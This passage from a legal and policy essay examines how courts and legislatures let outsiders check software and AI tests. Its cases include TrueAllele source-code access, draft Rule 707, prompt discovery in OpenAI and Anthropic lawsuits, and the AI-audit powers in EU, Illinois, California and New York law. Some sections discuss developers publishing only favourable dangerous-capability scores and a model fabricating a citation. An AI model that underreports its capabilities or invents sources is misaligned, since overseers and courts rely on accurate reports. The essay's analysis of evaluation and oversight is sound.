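These corrections weaken the court's argument for reading code, but they do not show that running a program is enough. STRmix's team recalculated intermediate steps, which outsiders can do only if they have the intermediate results and a precise description of the method. The FST testers still needed the code to confirm the cause. STRmix's team also said that its terms for inspecting code resembled those of Cybergenetics, so the three inspections may have failed partly because of the restrictions Adams had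 complained about. On this evidence, Adams was right to ask to both read the code and run the program.

### After the ruling

The New Jersey Supreme Court suspended the order on 4 March 2021 while it considered whether to hear the appeal. It is unclear whether Pickett's expert ever examined the code. The ruling is therefore not evidence that TrueAllele contains errors, and the appeal judges said they were not suggesting that it did.

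A federal judge in the Western District of Pennsylvania also ordered disclosure of the code in February 2021, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). In that case, *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), Cybergenetics had told the court it was unwilling to disclose the code but proposed terms in case the judge required it.

Later rulings mostly favoured the company. In *The People v. John Wakefield* (DiFiore, 2022), New York's highest court approved the use of TrueAllele and found no error in the refusal to disclose its code. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit also upheld the program's reliability and, the National Law Review reports, rejected the defendant's argument for access to the code. By then there were 42 validation studies, and the program's measured false-positive rate was one in 20,000. Five unconnected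 DNA programs had also produced a ratio similar to TrueAllele's.

That last comparison is better evidence than another study by Cybergenetics would have been. Separate teams are unlikely to have made the same coding mistake, so agreement between their programs makes a serious fault in that result less likely. The programs could still rely on the same mistaken assumption about DNA, and agreement on one sample is weak evidence of how they would perform on the next. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* reports that the defence in that case acknowledged that Cybergenetics had previously let defence experts review the code.

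New Jersey has since adopted a broader test for scientific evidence, which includes error rates as well as general acceptance. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, a murder case, Lemieux (2025) admitted results from STRmix. Adams had three days to review its code but could not build a working copy, partly because he lacked a licence file, so he could not confirm that he was reading the version used in the case. STRmix's developers learned of the problem only from his report, about eight months later. Another defence expert who had trouble with a newer version had asked them for help and got it.

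Lemieux gave Adams's opinions minimal weight. He also found that Heimdahl had made inaccurate claims about earlier software errors, including some from the brief in Pickett's case. The ruling shows that a right of access can achieve nothing if the reviewer does not report an obstacle in time for it to be removed.

### What carries over to AI audits

The distinction between running software and inspecting it applies most directly to the harness and the grading program. Both are ordinary software, and either could contain a rule like FST's that silently drops some of the data. Re-running the test would repeat the error, but an auditor might find it by reading the code or recalculating the scores from the raw transcripts. The model has no readable instructions, so an auditor usually has to run it to find out what it can do.

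An auditor of an AI model also has to know which version she is checking. The studies of TrueAllele covered older versions than the one used against Pickett, and a developer's safety tests may cover an earlier checkpoint than the one it releases. The developer should give the auditor a way to confirm that the tested and released versions match. If the review is short, both sides should make sure beforehand that the test software works.

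Protective orders could be adapted for AI audits. OpenAI's contracts with its embedded assessors let the company request redactions, whereas a judge decides what a protective order allows and can hear complaints about it. A regulator or an independent arbitrator could take the judge's role. The New Jersey court's questions about need would also be useful. An auditor could be required to say exactly what she wants and give a technical reason for it, and a developer that objected to the risk would have to explain why no safeguard was adequate.

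The constitutional argument does not extend to auditors of AI systems. Pickett had a right to the code because the state wanted to use its output to imprison him, and an auditor does not face prison if a developer's test is wrong. The people whom a dangerous model might harm have a serious interest in the test, but they are not defendants and usually have no hearing at which to challenge it. The argument would apply much more directly if a prosecutor used an AI system's output as evidence, the kind of problem a proposed federal rule on machine output is meant to address.

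The remedy also differs. A prosecutor who cannot produce the code may be barred from using the DNA evidence, so he has a strong reason to press the company for the code. An AI developer that refuses an auditor rarely faces a comparable loss.

A criminal trial also has an opposing party with a strong reason to look for mistakes. Adams worked for the defence, so Cybergenetics did not choose or pay him. A government could create a similar role in AI by funding a team to argue against a developer's safety claims. Such a team would have its own bias, as Schwartz suggested Adams did when she noted that he had only ever worked for a firm that defence lawyers hire. In court, a judge decides between the two sides. An AI regulator would have to do the same, because otherwise the developer could publish a rebuttal and release the model anyway.

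## US court disputes over machine output and AI testing

Corey Pickett's lawyers could question the man who wrote TrueAllele, but in American federal courts a party can sometimes show a jury a program's output without calling anyone who understands the program. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require that party to prove the output is reliable, and the draft guidance for judges covers access for opponents and independent evaluators. In two copyright cases, the usual positions were reversed, with OpenAI and Anthropic asking for the full record of their opponents' tests of ChatGPT and Claude.

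### When no expert testifies

Under Rule 702, a party calling an expert witness in federal court must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. The judge decides this without the jury present and may consider whether anyone has tested the method and how often it goes wrong.

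Courts can apply similar scrutiny to experts who rely on AI. Daniel Capra, a law professor who drafts rules for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), collected examples for its May meeting. In a New York state case about a trust, an expert had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft Copilot but could not remember what he had typed, so the court could not repeat his check. The court entered a prompt of its own into Copilot several times, got a different figure each time, and found the expert's calculations untrustworthy.

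Rule 702 does not clearly apply if nobody testifies as an expert. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman mailed an Apple AirTag, a tracking device, to her own home and traced it to the defendant's address. She could not explain how the device worked, and had done only one trial run, sending mail to her brother, which arrived. A federal appeals court accepted her evidence under the rule on authenticity, which requires only enough evidence for a jury to find that a process gives accurate results. Capra thinks her evidence was adequate only because that standard is so low. One successful trial is very little validation, even if few people would doubt the result.

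### How the draft rule changed

The idea of a new Rule 707 dates from November 2024, when it accompanied a proposal on authenticating evidence, according to the National Law Review. A revised, two-sentence version went out for public comment in August 2025, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) discussed changes to it that November. After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) rewrote it in May 2026. The table compares the last two versions.

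| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it | The same, but only for products of "artificial intelligence" |
| Reliability standard | The requirements of Rule 702 | The same four requirements, written out |
| Expert to explain the system to the judge | Not mentioned | Ordinarily required, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
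| Notice to the other side | Not mentioned | Required |
| Exception | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a judge may accept without proof |

Under the May version, a party would usually need an expert to satisfy the judge, but could still present the output to the jury without one, leaving the opponent with nobody to cross-examine. The committee's explanatory note suggests that judges warn jurors about this kind of evidence. In November 2025, the committee had favoured telling jurors not to assume that machine evidence was reliable "or unreliable" just because a machine produced it. The May version drops "or unreliable", so it warns only against assuming the evidence is reliable.

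### Access beyond the developer's own studies

Earlier drafts of the note addressed whether opponents and independent researchers had enough access to go beyond the developer's own validation studies. None of the changes that the committee tentatively approved in November 2025 dealt with access, but the May 2026 note still covers it. Under that note, judges would usually consider whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators could use it, for example through "meaningfully available research licenses". A licence on the terms Cybergenetics first offered Pickett's expert would be hard to call meaningfully available.

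The note also directs judges to consider the system's records, including what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. The opposing party should get information similar to what a human expert would have to disclose.

This is much weaker than a right to repeat the test. A judge would weigh access as one factor among several, and could admit the output of a system that no outsider had examined. Under the note, a party can also overcome the lack of any explanation for a system's reasoning if an expert describes how the system was trained and if validation studies show a low error rate. The note does not require outsiders to carry out those studies.

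The rule also has an odd gap. Mark Perlin testified about TrueAllele in Pickett's case, so in federal court the same evidence would fall under Rule 702, and the new guidance on access would not directly apply. A party with a secretive supplier could call a friendly expert to try to avoid the question of access.

Validation studies can mislead. Capra's memo quotes an article by Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito about a program that was trained to tell huskies from wolves but learned to look for snow in the background, because one animal's pictures usually had it. Anyone who re-ran the program on similar photographs would have confirmed its accuracy. An outsider who could choose the photographs might have tried a husky on grass. The committee's note covers part of this problem, because it would have judges consider whether the developer's tests resembled the circumstances of the case.

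In another article in the memo, Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney argue that good independent testing could make up for the lack of a full explanation. But they found that outsiders had done little testing of the AI programs used in the justice system, partly because the code is proprietary, and that the results were mixed. If judges took the access guidance seriously, they might at first exclude a lot of evidence. That would be inconvenient for the parties, but suppliers who want to sell to police forces and litigants would then have a reason to give researchers access.

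### Too broad, too early, too much litigation

Most commenters on the August 2025 draft thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, read literally, the phrase covers a computer printout. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

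The committee accepted the complaint about breadth but did not adopt Roth's wording. Its new definition of AI comes from a 2020 statute and covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This excludes the printout, but it may also exclude the AirTag, which reports a location and does not obviously predict or recommend anything. In November 2025 the committee had declined to limit the rule to machine learning, partly because it thought other sophisticated computer systems also needed regulating. That was a good reason, but the narrower definition makes it less clear which of those systems the rule would cover.

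A second complaint was that the rule was premature. A few commentators thought there was no problem yet to solve. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2026) had concerns about the wording and asked the committee to pause while the technology was changing quickly. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

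Capra's own examples give the second group only modest support. *Gafford* fits, although it concerned a familiar consumer device. In *United States v. Gogic*, a drug-trafficking case, the government offered spreadsheets of intercepted messages, which defence experts said AI had probably helped to create. The judge applied the existing rules and refused to admit the spreadsheets without further proof of accuracy. *Gatlin v. Welle* concerns a man whom police arrested after a false facial recognition match, but his lawsuit is about police training, not what a jury may see. Published rulings are still a poor way to count the problem, because there may be no ruling if a defence lawyer never challenges a program's output.

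Some critics also feared that the rule would encourage parties to replace experts with software. Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this", which seems right. The rule would add a hurdle where there are currently very few.

A more practical objection, raised in comments reported in LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), is that the draft would cause too much "satellite litigation", meaning disputes about the software that distract from the case itself. Every contested output could need a hearing, an expert and many technical documents, and a wealthy party could use these to wear down a poorer one. The May draft would have the parties deal with reliability before trial and would not require them to prove facts that a judge can accept without proof. Capra also argues that judges already apply Rule 702 quite well to experts who use AI.

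These replies are reasonable, but they reduce the cost only somewhat. Someone with a small claim may not be able to afford an expert to explain a program, even if the program works well. Judges can keep hearings short when the output matters little or the opponent cannot point to a plausible fault. When the output could decide the case, a hearing about its reliability is a reasonable use of the court's time.

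One witness at the January hearings wanted the committee to write standards for machines instead of making readers translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into the world of algorithms (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet*, 2026). Capra answers that the same program would then face one standard when an expert relied on it and another when nobody did, which would invite parties to choose whichever was easier.

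The committee arranged to discuss the rule with technical experts and lawyers at its meeting on 15 October 2026, instead of sending the May draft out for comment. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* proposed that they consider whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. It is unclear what the committee decided in October, but the rule could not have taken effect then because the committee had already agreed that the revised text would need another round of public comment.

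### OpenAI asks for the failed prompts

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors claimed that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books without permission. Their side had tested ChatGPT before suing, and the complaint relied on some of the results. Rule 707 would probably not apply to results like these, because the authors were using ChatGPT's answers to show what it produces, not to prove that the answers were true.

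OpenAI suspected that the authors had "offered up only their preferred, cherry-picked results", according to its argument as quoted by Bloomberg Law. It asked for the testers' account information, records of the testing process, and all prompts and outputs, including those that did not help the authors.

The authors relied on the work product rule, which protects material prepared in anticipation of a lawsuit. Fact work product is information a party has gathered, and a court can order its disclosure more easily. Opinion work product reveals a lawyer's thoughts, theories and strategy, and is "virtually undiscoverable". A party that uses protected material in court gives up, or waives, some of the protection. The waiver for fact work product can extend to other material on the same subject, but with opinion work product the opponent can get more only if the lawyer's thinking is itself at issue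 and the need is compelling.

On 24 June 2024, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ruled for OpenAI. He considered the test results closer to bare facts than to legal opinion, and held that the authors suing OpenAI had waived protection by including a large subset of the results in their complaint. The authors argued that OpenAI could run its own tests. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025), Illman answered that OpenAI could not replicate the authors' tests without the exact account settings and prompts.

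District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed the order on 8 August. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024) quotes her main reason, that lawyers had written the prompts, which revealed their "mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT". The prompts were therefore opinion work product. The plaintiffs had waived protection for the prompts that supported their claim, but McGuireWoods (2024) explains that the waiver did not extend to results left out of the complaint. OpenAI had not shown a compelling need for the rest.

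Illman was right about replication, and his point applies equally to OpenAI's own score for o3 on FrontierMath. But OpenAI owned ChatGPT and could run as many tests as it liked, which put it in a much better position than the outsiders who wanted to check that score.

### Five million conversations with Claude

Anthropic made a similar request the following year, in a lawsuit by music publishers over song lyrics. According to the ruling in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), the publishers had handed over 4,659 prompts with Claude's answers and said these were all they had relied on. Anthropic also wanted the prompts and answers they had not relied on, arguing that the successes would mean little if they had "required hundreds of unsuccessful attempts".

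Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen followed *Tremblay* in treating the undisclosed prompts and settings as work product. She found waiver a closer question, because the publishers had alleged that infringement was easy and happened on a massive scale, and failed attempts could help Anthropic rebut that. But the publishers had so far cited their prompts only as examples, and nobody knew what evidence they would use to prove scale. She refused Anthropic's very broad request and left it free to ask later for specific facts behind specific claims.

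In the same order, she made Anthropic produce a random sample of 5 million prompts and answers from Claude's records, half from before the lawsuit and half from after. The publishers wanted records relating to song lyrics. The parties had agreed to assume that these made up about 6 in every 100,000 records, so the sample should contain about 300. A random count of that size typically varies by up to 34 either way, or about 11 per cent, which was the margin of error she chose. Anthropic had proposed a margin of 25 per cent, which would have required about 1 million records, while the publishers' 5 per cent would have required nearly 26 million.

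Van Keulen gave less credit to Anthropic's expert partly because of a faulty citation in the expert's written statement. Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format the citation, and Claude had invented the article's title and authors.

The order did not require anyone to run a new test of Claude. But in a dispute about how often people get lyrics from it, a random sample of real use is better evidence than a lawyer's prompts, even if the failed prompts are included, because lawyers looking for infringement don't write the same prompts as ordinary users.

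### Why the missing results matter

Suppose lawyers try 500 different prompts once each, and ten of the prompts make a chatbot reproduce a passage from a book. The complaint quotes those ten. If every prompt had the same 2 per cent chance of success, a developer that re-ran the ten once each would have about an 82 per cent chance of getting no passages. That would show that the lawyers' results were largely luck.

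But the ten prompts might work every time and the other 490 never. Re-running the ten would then reproduce all ten passages, and the developer would learn nothing about the failures. Ten reliable successes are enough to show that the chatbot *can* reproduce the book, but the developer needs to know about the 490 failures to assess a claim that it does so readily.

The same is true when a developer designs the test. If a company tries five harnesses and publishes only the lowest score for dangerous capability, anyone might be able to repeat that result, but an auditor would still need to know about the other four scores. This is a reason to give auditors access to unreported results, whoever ran the test. Outside evaluators could fairly make the same complaint about OpenAI that OpenAI makes about cherry-picking by others.

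Courts still have a good reason to protect private preparation, because lawyers need to be able to test bad ideas and abandon them. If they had to give every failed prompt to the other side, careful lawyers would test less, and some would sue on weaker evidence because they had been afraid to look for problems. The prompts would also reveal the lawyers' strategy to their opponent. In *Tremblay*, OpenAI could investigate without that information.

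Courts are still working out the limits of the protection. The Utah State Bar (2026) wrote in August that no appeals court had settled the main questions about AI prompts. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* describes two rulings with different outcomes. In New York, Judge Jed Rakoff refused to protect documents that a criminal defendant had made with a public AI tool without his lawyer's direction. In Michigan, a magistrate judge protected the ChatGPT queries of someone representing himself.

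Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege and Discovery* (2026) treats expert witnesses' prompts as possibly part of the method they have to disclose. It seems sensible to let lawyers explore in private but require disclosure from experts. An expert who tells a jury that a model produced lyrics in 40 of 50 attempts should have to say how she chose those 50 and whether there were others.

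A developer has a much weaker claim to secrecy on these grounds for safety tests it runs before a release. It usually runs them to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell, not to prepare for a lawsuit, and outsiders often cannot test the unreleased model. A company could try to gain the protection by having its lawyers direct the tests. A rule requiring developers to report every run that bears on a published safety claim would need to address that possibility, perhaps by requiring them to disclose the number of attempts, the settings and the scores, but not the lawyers' advice about them.

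## The EU AI Act and US state laws

A legislature can let an official or an auditor examine an AI model before anyone sues, whereas a court can order a company to hand over its test records only after someone has brought a case. The European Union has given its executive, the European Commission, the power to test AI models itself. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. California has written rules for auditors and New York has written rules for what developers must disclose, but neither state's new laws require a developer to accept an outside test.

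| Law | Who may check | What triggers the check | Who chooses the method | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | Too little information about compliance, or a possible systemic risk | The Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor the developer hires | Every year from 2028 | The auditor, but only to check compliance | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
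| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Registered auditors and state-designated verifiers | The developer's choice, or an audit duty in some other law | The auditor or verifier | None for declining an audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Any outside evaluators the developer decides to use | The developer's choice | Whatever the two sides agree | $1 million, then $3 million, for breaking the Act's own duties |

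### The Commission's power to test a model

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. According to the Commission's *Article 92*, it may evaluate a model if the developer's documents don't provide enough information to tell whether the developer has complied with the Act. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, which means a large-scale danger from one of the most capable models. Such an investigation may follow a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, but the AI Office can start one without an alert. It must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and tell the developer why it wants access, but it does not need the developer's consent.

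Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. The Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numerical settings that training produces), the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. Access may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees". OpenAI's chief executive promised embedded assessors this standard of access, but OpenAI's agreements then fell short of it. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

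Some of the rules would solve problems that outside evaluators have already had. The Commission can set minimum speeds for the connection to the model, so a developer could not satisfy a request with an interface too slow to finish the test. It can also make the developer turn off logging of the Commission's use of the model, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. The Commission could then keep its tasks secret even on the developer's servers and reuse them on the next model.

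The Commission can also design its own test, since neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires it to use the developer's tasks or pass mark. In the hypothetical example of the 100 dangerous tasks, the AI Office could repeat the developer's test and get a score of 23 instead of the developer's 18. It could then give the model better tools and get 41, or replace the tasks with its own.

Repeating the developer's test might be harder to arrange. Article 92 gives access to a model, but a re-run also needs the developer's prompts, harness and marking scheme, which neither text mentions. The AI Office could try to get them through its separate power to demand information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls that power the foundation of the Act's enforcement, and a developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers can be fined. The Commission could also list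 the harness among the "tools" and "components" that a decision on access has to specify. A developer might object that its harness is not part of the model. It could also dispute how much the Commission needs, because the regulation requires only access "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation".

Before it asks for access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" about the developer's internal tests and safeguards. This would be a good time to learn which test results the developer's safety argument depends on, so that the AI Office could repeat those tests first.

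### Which experts the Commission may use

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation for it. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, pick from a standing list after a public call, or use its ordinary purchasing procedure. The developer can object to an expert, but this ends the appointment only if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the Act's criteria. The Commission can also dismiss an expert who loses independence or handles secrets carelessly.

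When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with the developer, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared owners, managers, staff and resources. This rule is sensible but will be awkward to apply because the field is small. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with OpenAI. Disqualifying everyone with a recent contract would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. However, the Commission only has to take such contracts into account, so it could still appoint METR, for example, to examine another company's model if it judged the conflict small enough.

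### What happens if a developer refuses

A developer that denies the Commission access risks a fine under Article 101 of the Act, a far stronger threat than a withheld audit opinion. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the maximum as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million.

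The Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market if there is an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A refusal to give access might count as the breach, but the Commission would still have to show the urgent risk, which may be hard for a model it has never been allowed to test.

A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's secrets removed. The outside lawyers and technical experts it hires can usually see the rest of the file without redactions, on condition that they don't share it with anyone, even the developer. This resembles the protective order in the Pickett case, except that the Commission both investigates and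 sets the terms.

The arrangement helps a developer contest a test it could not see in advance. But the right to see the file does not cover the Commission's internal documents, and the regulation does not specify whether these include the tasks and transcripts of an evaluation. If they do, a developer could be fined partly because of a test it cannot repeat, and a faulty answer key like FrontierMath's would be very hard to expose. The Commission could avoid this by citing the transcripts in its preliminary findings, because it would then have to hand them over.

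The Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92. Nobody yet knows how much access it will ask for or how developers will respond.

### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

Article 92 has no effect until the Commission decides to use it. Developers can commit to more regular outside testing by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign that summer. A company that signs can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the Act.

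Under the code's chapter on safety and security, signatories commit to having independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The developer chooses the evaluators, who need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models, and adequate information security. The developer must give them enough access, time and information, including its test sets and earlier results where appropriate. An evaluator with all of that could re-run some of the developer's tests, although the code does not specifically require re-runs.

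One of the two exceptions lets a developer do without outside evaluators if it has searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to make the work attractive. A company could offer a short contract with severe limits on publication and truthfully report that no suitable evaluator had accepted.

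The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed fully. The developer must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on a set of quick benchmarks. This avoids a long evaluation of a minor update. But the developer runs the benchmarks itself, so a bug in its test harness could make the new model fail tasks it can do. The developer could then qualify for the exception without bringing in the outside evaluator who might have found the bug. An independent re-run of the quick benchmarks would take little work and remove most of this risk.

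### What an Illinois auditor would check

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, became law in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the annual audit requirement a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the audit requirement applies to developers that build the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, and that neither California nor New York has a similar requirement.

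Both law firms describe an audit of compliance. The bill's text from the Illinois General Assembly requires each large developer to have a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework must address how the company reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively internally, and how it uses third parties to assess the risks, but the company decides the details.

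In the invented case, the framework might commit the company to running the 100 dangerous tasks with its usual harness and adding safeguards if the model scores 20 or higher. An Illinois auditor could check that the company ran the tasks, recorded 18 and acted accordingly. A duty to audit compliance does not obviously entitle her to run the model herself. If she did run it and got 23, she would have good reason to ask how the company deals with scores close to the threshold. The score of 41 with better tools would probably be irrelevant to her report, because the company never promised to use better tools, so she could find full compliance even if the company's test badly underestimates what the model can do.

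A framework could promise more than this. If a developer promised to have an outsider replicate every result close to a threshold, an auditor could check whether it had done so, and the promise would be worth much more than it was in the voluntary policies that Stelling and colleagues scored. But the same rule gives a cautious company a reason to promise as little as it can. A legislature that wants re-runs would do better to require them than to hope that developers volunteer them.

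The penalties are also small for companies of this size. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in under half an hour. Based on Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates, the first fine might cost no more than an audit that includes re-runs. Even so, few large companies would openly break the law, since a public lawsuit would damage them in other ways. The size of the fines matters more in a private dispute over whether the auditor may see another document or run another test.

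MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the delay until 2028 leaves roughly a year and a half to build the expertise that the audits will need. How auditors use that time may decide whether the Illinois audit includes any technical work, because they will find it easier to insist on repeating an AI test if their profession has agreed on how to do it.

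### California regulates the auditors

California added two laws under Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2026, and neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. AB 1405 applies to people who audit AI for others. From January 2029, they must register with the state before offering or carrying out a "covered AI audit" in California. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon does not clearly fit the definition. As in Illinois, an auditor might repeat such a test to check that a control works, but AB 1405 gives the auditor no right to access the model.

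The law does better on disclosing missing evidence. The auditor's report must describe anything within its scope that she did not assess, and any important gaps in the information, systems or access she had. A developer could still refuse a re-run, but the auditor would have to report the refusal if the test was within the audit's scope. The law requires her to give the report to the company she audited but does not require anyone to publish it, so people outside the company may never learn about the gaps.

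AB 1405 also forbids auditors from evaluating their own work, including any assessment they "materially designed" for the company. If Apollo Research's work inside OpenAI were a covered audit, the rule could bar Apollo from evaluating controls that rely on the scheming scenarios it helped develop. Anyone who held a position of responsibility in the audited area within the past year could not work on the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead, which suits an audit of paperwork better than a test of how accurately a model answers questions about pathogens.

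California's other law, SB 813, deals more directly with testing. By January 2028, a state agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. A designated organisation could therefore choose its own tests. The agency could suspend it for poor work, weak security or a conflict of interest. The organisation may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

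SB 813 provides no way to gain access to a company that refuses. It states that a developer need not engage such an organisation before developing or releasing a model. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier draft that gave developers an incentive to seek certification. In lawsuits over injury or damage, certification would have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The final law only makes an audit under one of its standards relevant, but not conclusive, evidence in such a lawsuit.

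The legislature was probably right to drop the presumption. A developer with that much to gain from a certificate would have looked for the most lenient certifier, and an injured person would have had to rebut a test she could not repeat. But the legislature did not replace the presumption, so a developer's main reasons to submit to certification are its reputation and a modest advantage in court.

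### New York removed its outside review

The original proposal for New York's RAISE Act would have required a third party to review a developer's safety plan. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reports that legislators removed that requirement before they passed the bill in 2025, after objections that included its cost. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

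Only a duty to disclose remains. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no third-party evaluators could comply by saying so. If its framework had promised outside replication, the developer could withdraw the promise by publishing the change and a justification within 30 days.

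Two other duties in the New York law could help an outside checker indirectly. A developer must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. Apollo Research has argued that outsiders mostly miss this period of internal use, although a summary would show them much less than an embedded assessor would see. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A company that announced only its most reassuring score might well break that rule, but the law gives auditors no means to look for the unreported runs.

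BillTrack50 lists maximum penalties under New York's Act of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in Illinois. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act and could perhaps ask for fuller summaries. It is less clear whether the office could restore the outside review that the legislature removed.

### A safe harbour for outside researchers

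All of these laws concern officials or professionals with some recognised role. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed protections for everyone else in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Developers' terms of service often forbid things a safety researcher needs to try, such as persuading a model to give dangerous instructions. A researcher who tries them may lose her account and could face a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report flaws responsibly, or suspend their accounts for this work.

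A criminal could claim to be a researcher. To guard against this, the proposal would either let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers beforehand or give suspended users an independent appeal. Neither method will identify everyone correctly. A developer could still block an account that was plainly causing harm, and the promise would not protect someone who used her findings to hurt people.

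The EU's code contains a narrower version of this. Signatories agree to give enough outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with fewer safeguards, and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing. The evaluators must respect users' private data, avoid endangering the public, and follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are exempt from this commitment too.

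A safe harbour protects people who test systems they can already access, so it would not have helped anyone check OpenAI's December 2024 score for o3, which came from an unreleased version. A promise not to sue also does not oblige a developer to hand over a marking scheme or an early checkpoint. An AI researcher with a safe harbour can do the equivalent of the West Virginia team's road tests but, unlike recognised vehicle testers in Europe, has no right to the settings of the official test.

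A safe harbour is still worth having. If a researcher finds that a public model does something its developer says it cannot do, a regulator can investigate the discrepancy. The proposal would also place little burden on developers, who would mainly have to refrain from certain actions.

### Should the state or private auditors hold the power?

Security is a good reason to reserve compulsory access for the state. A model's weights may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor or a hostile government, and every organisation that can demand them is another place they could be stolen from. The Commission has to assess an expert's security before appointing it. Government agencies can be careless too, and one that held several companies' weights would be an unusually attractive target, so agencies should test models on the developers' own machines wherever they can.

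The state is also easier to hold to account. The Commission must give reasons for demanding access and hear the developer before fining it, and a court can review its actions. A private auditor with the same powers could damage a company through incompetence and answer only to its client. Developers could also fairly complain if dozens of organisations could each insist on repeating the same test. Giving the power to governments reduces this duplication but doesn't end it, because a company may face demands from Illinois, the EU and the auditor mentioned in the voluntary White House Accord at the same time. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept reports prepared for similar requirements where practicable, and other regulators could do the same.

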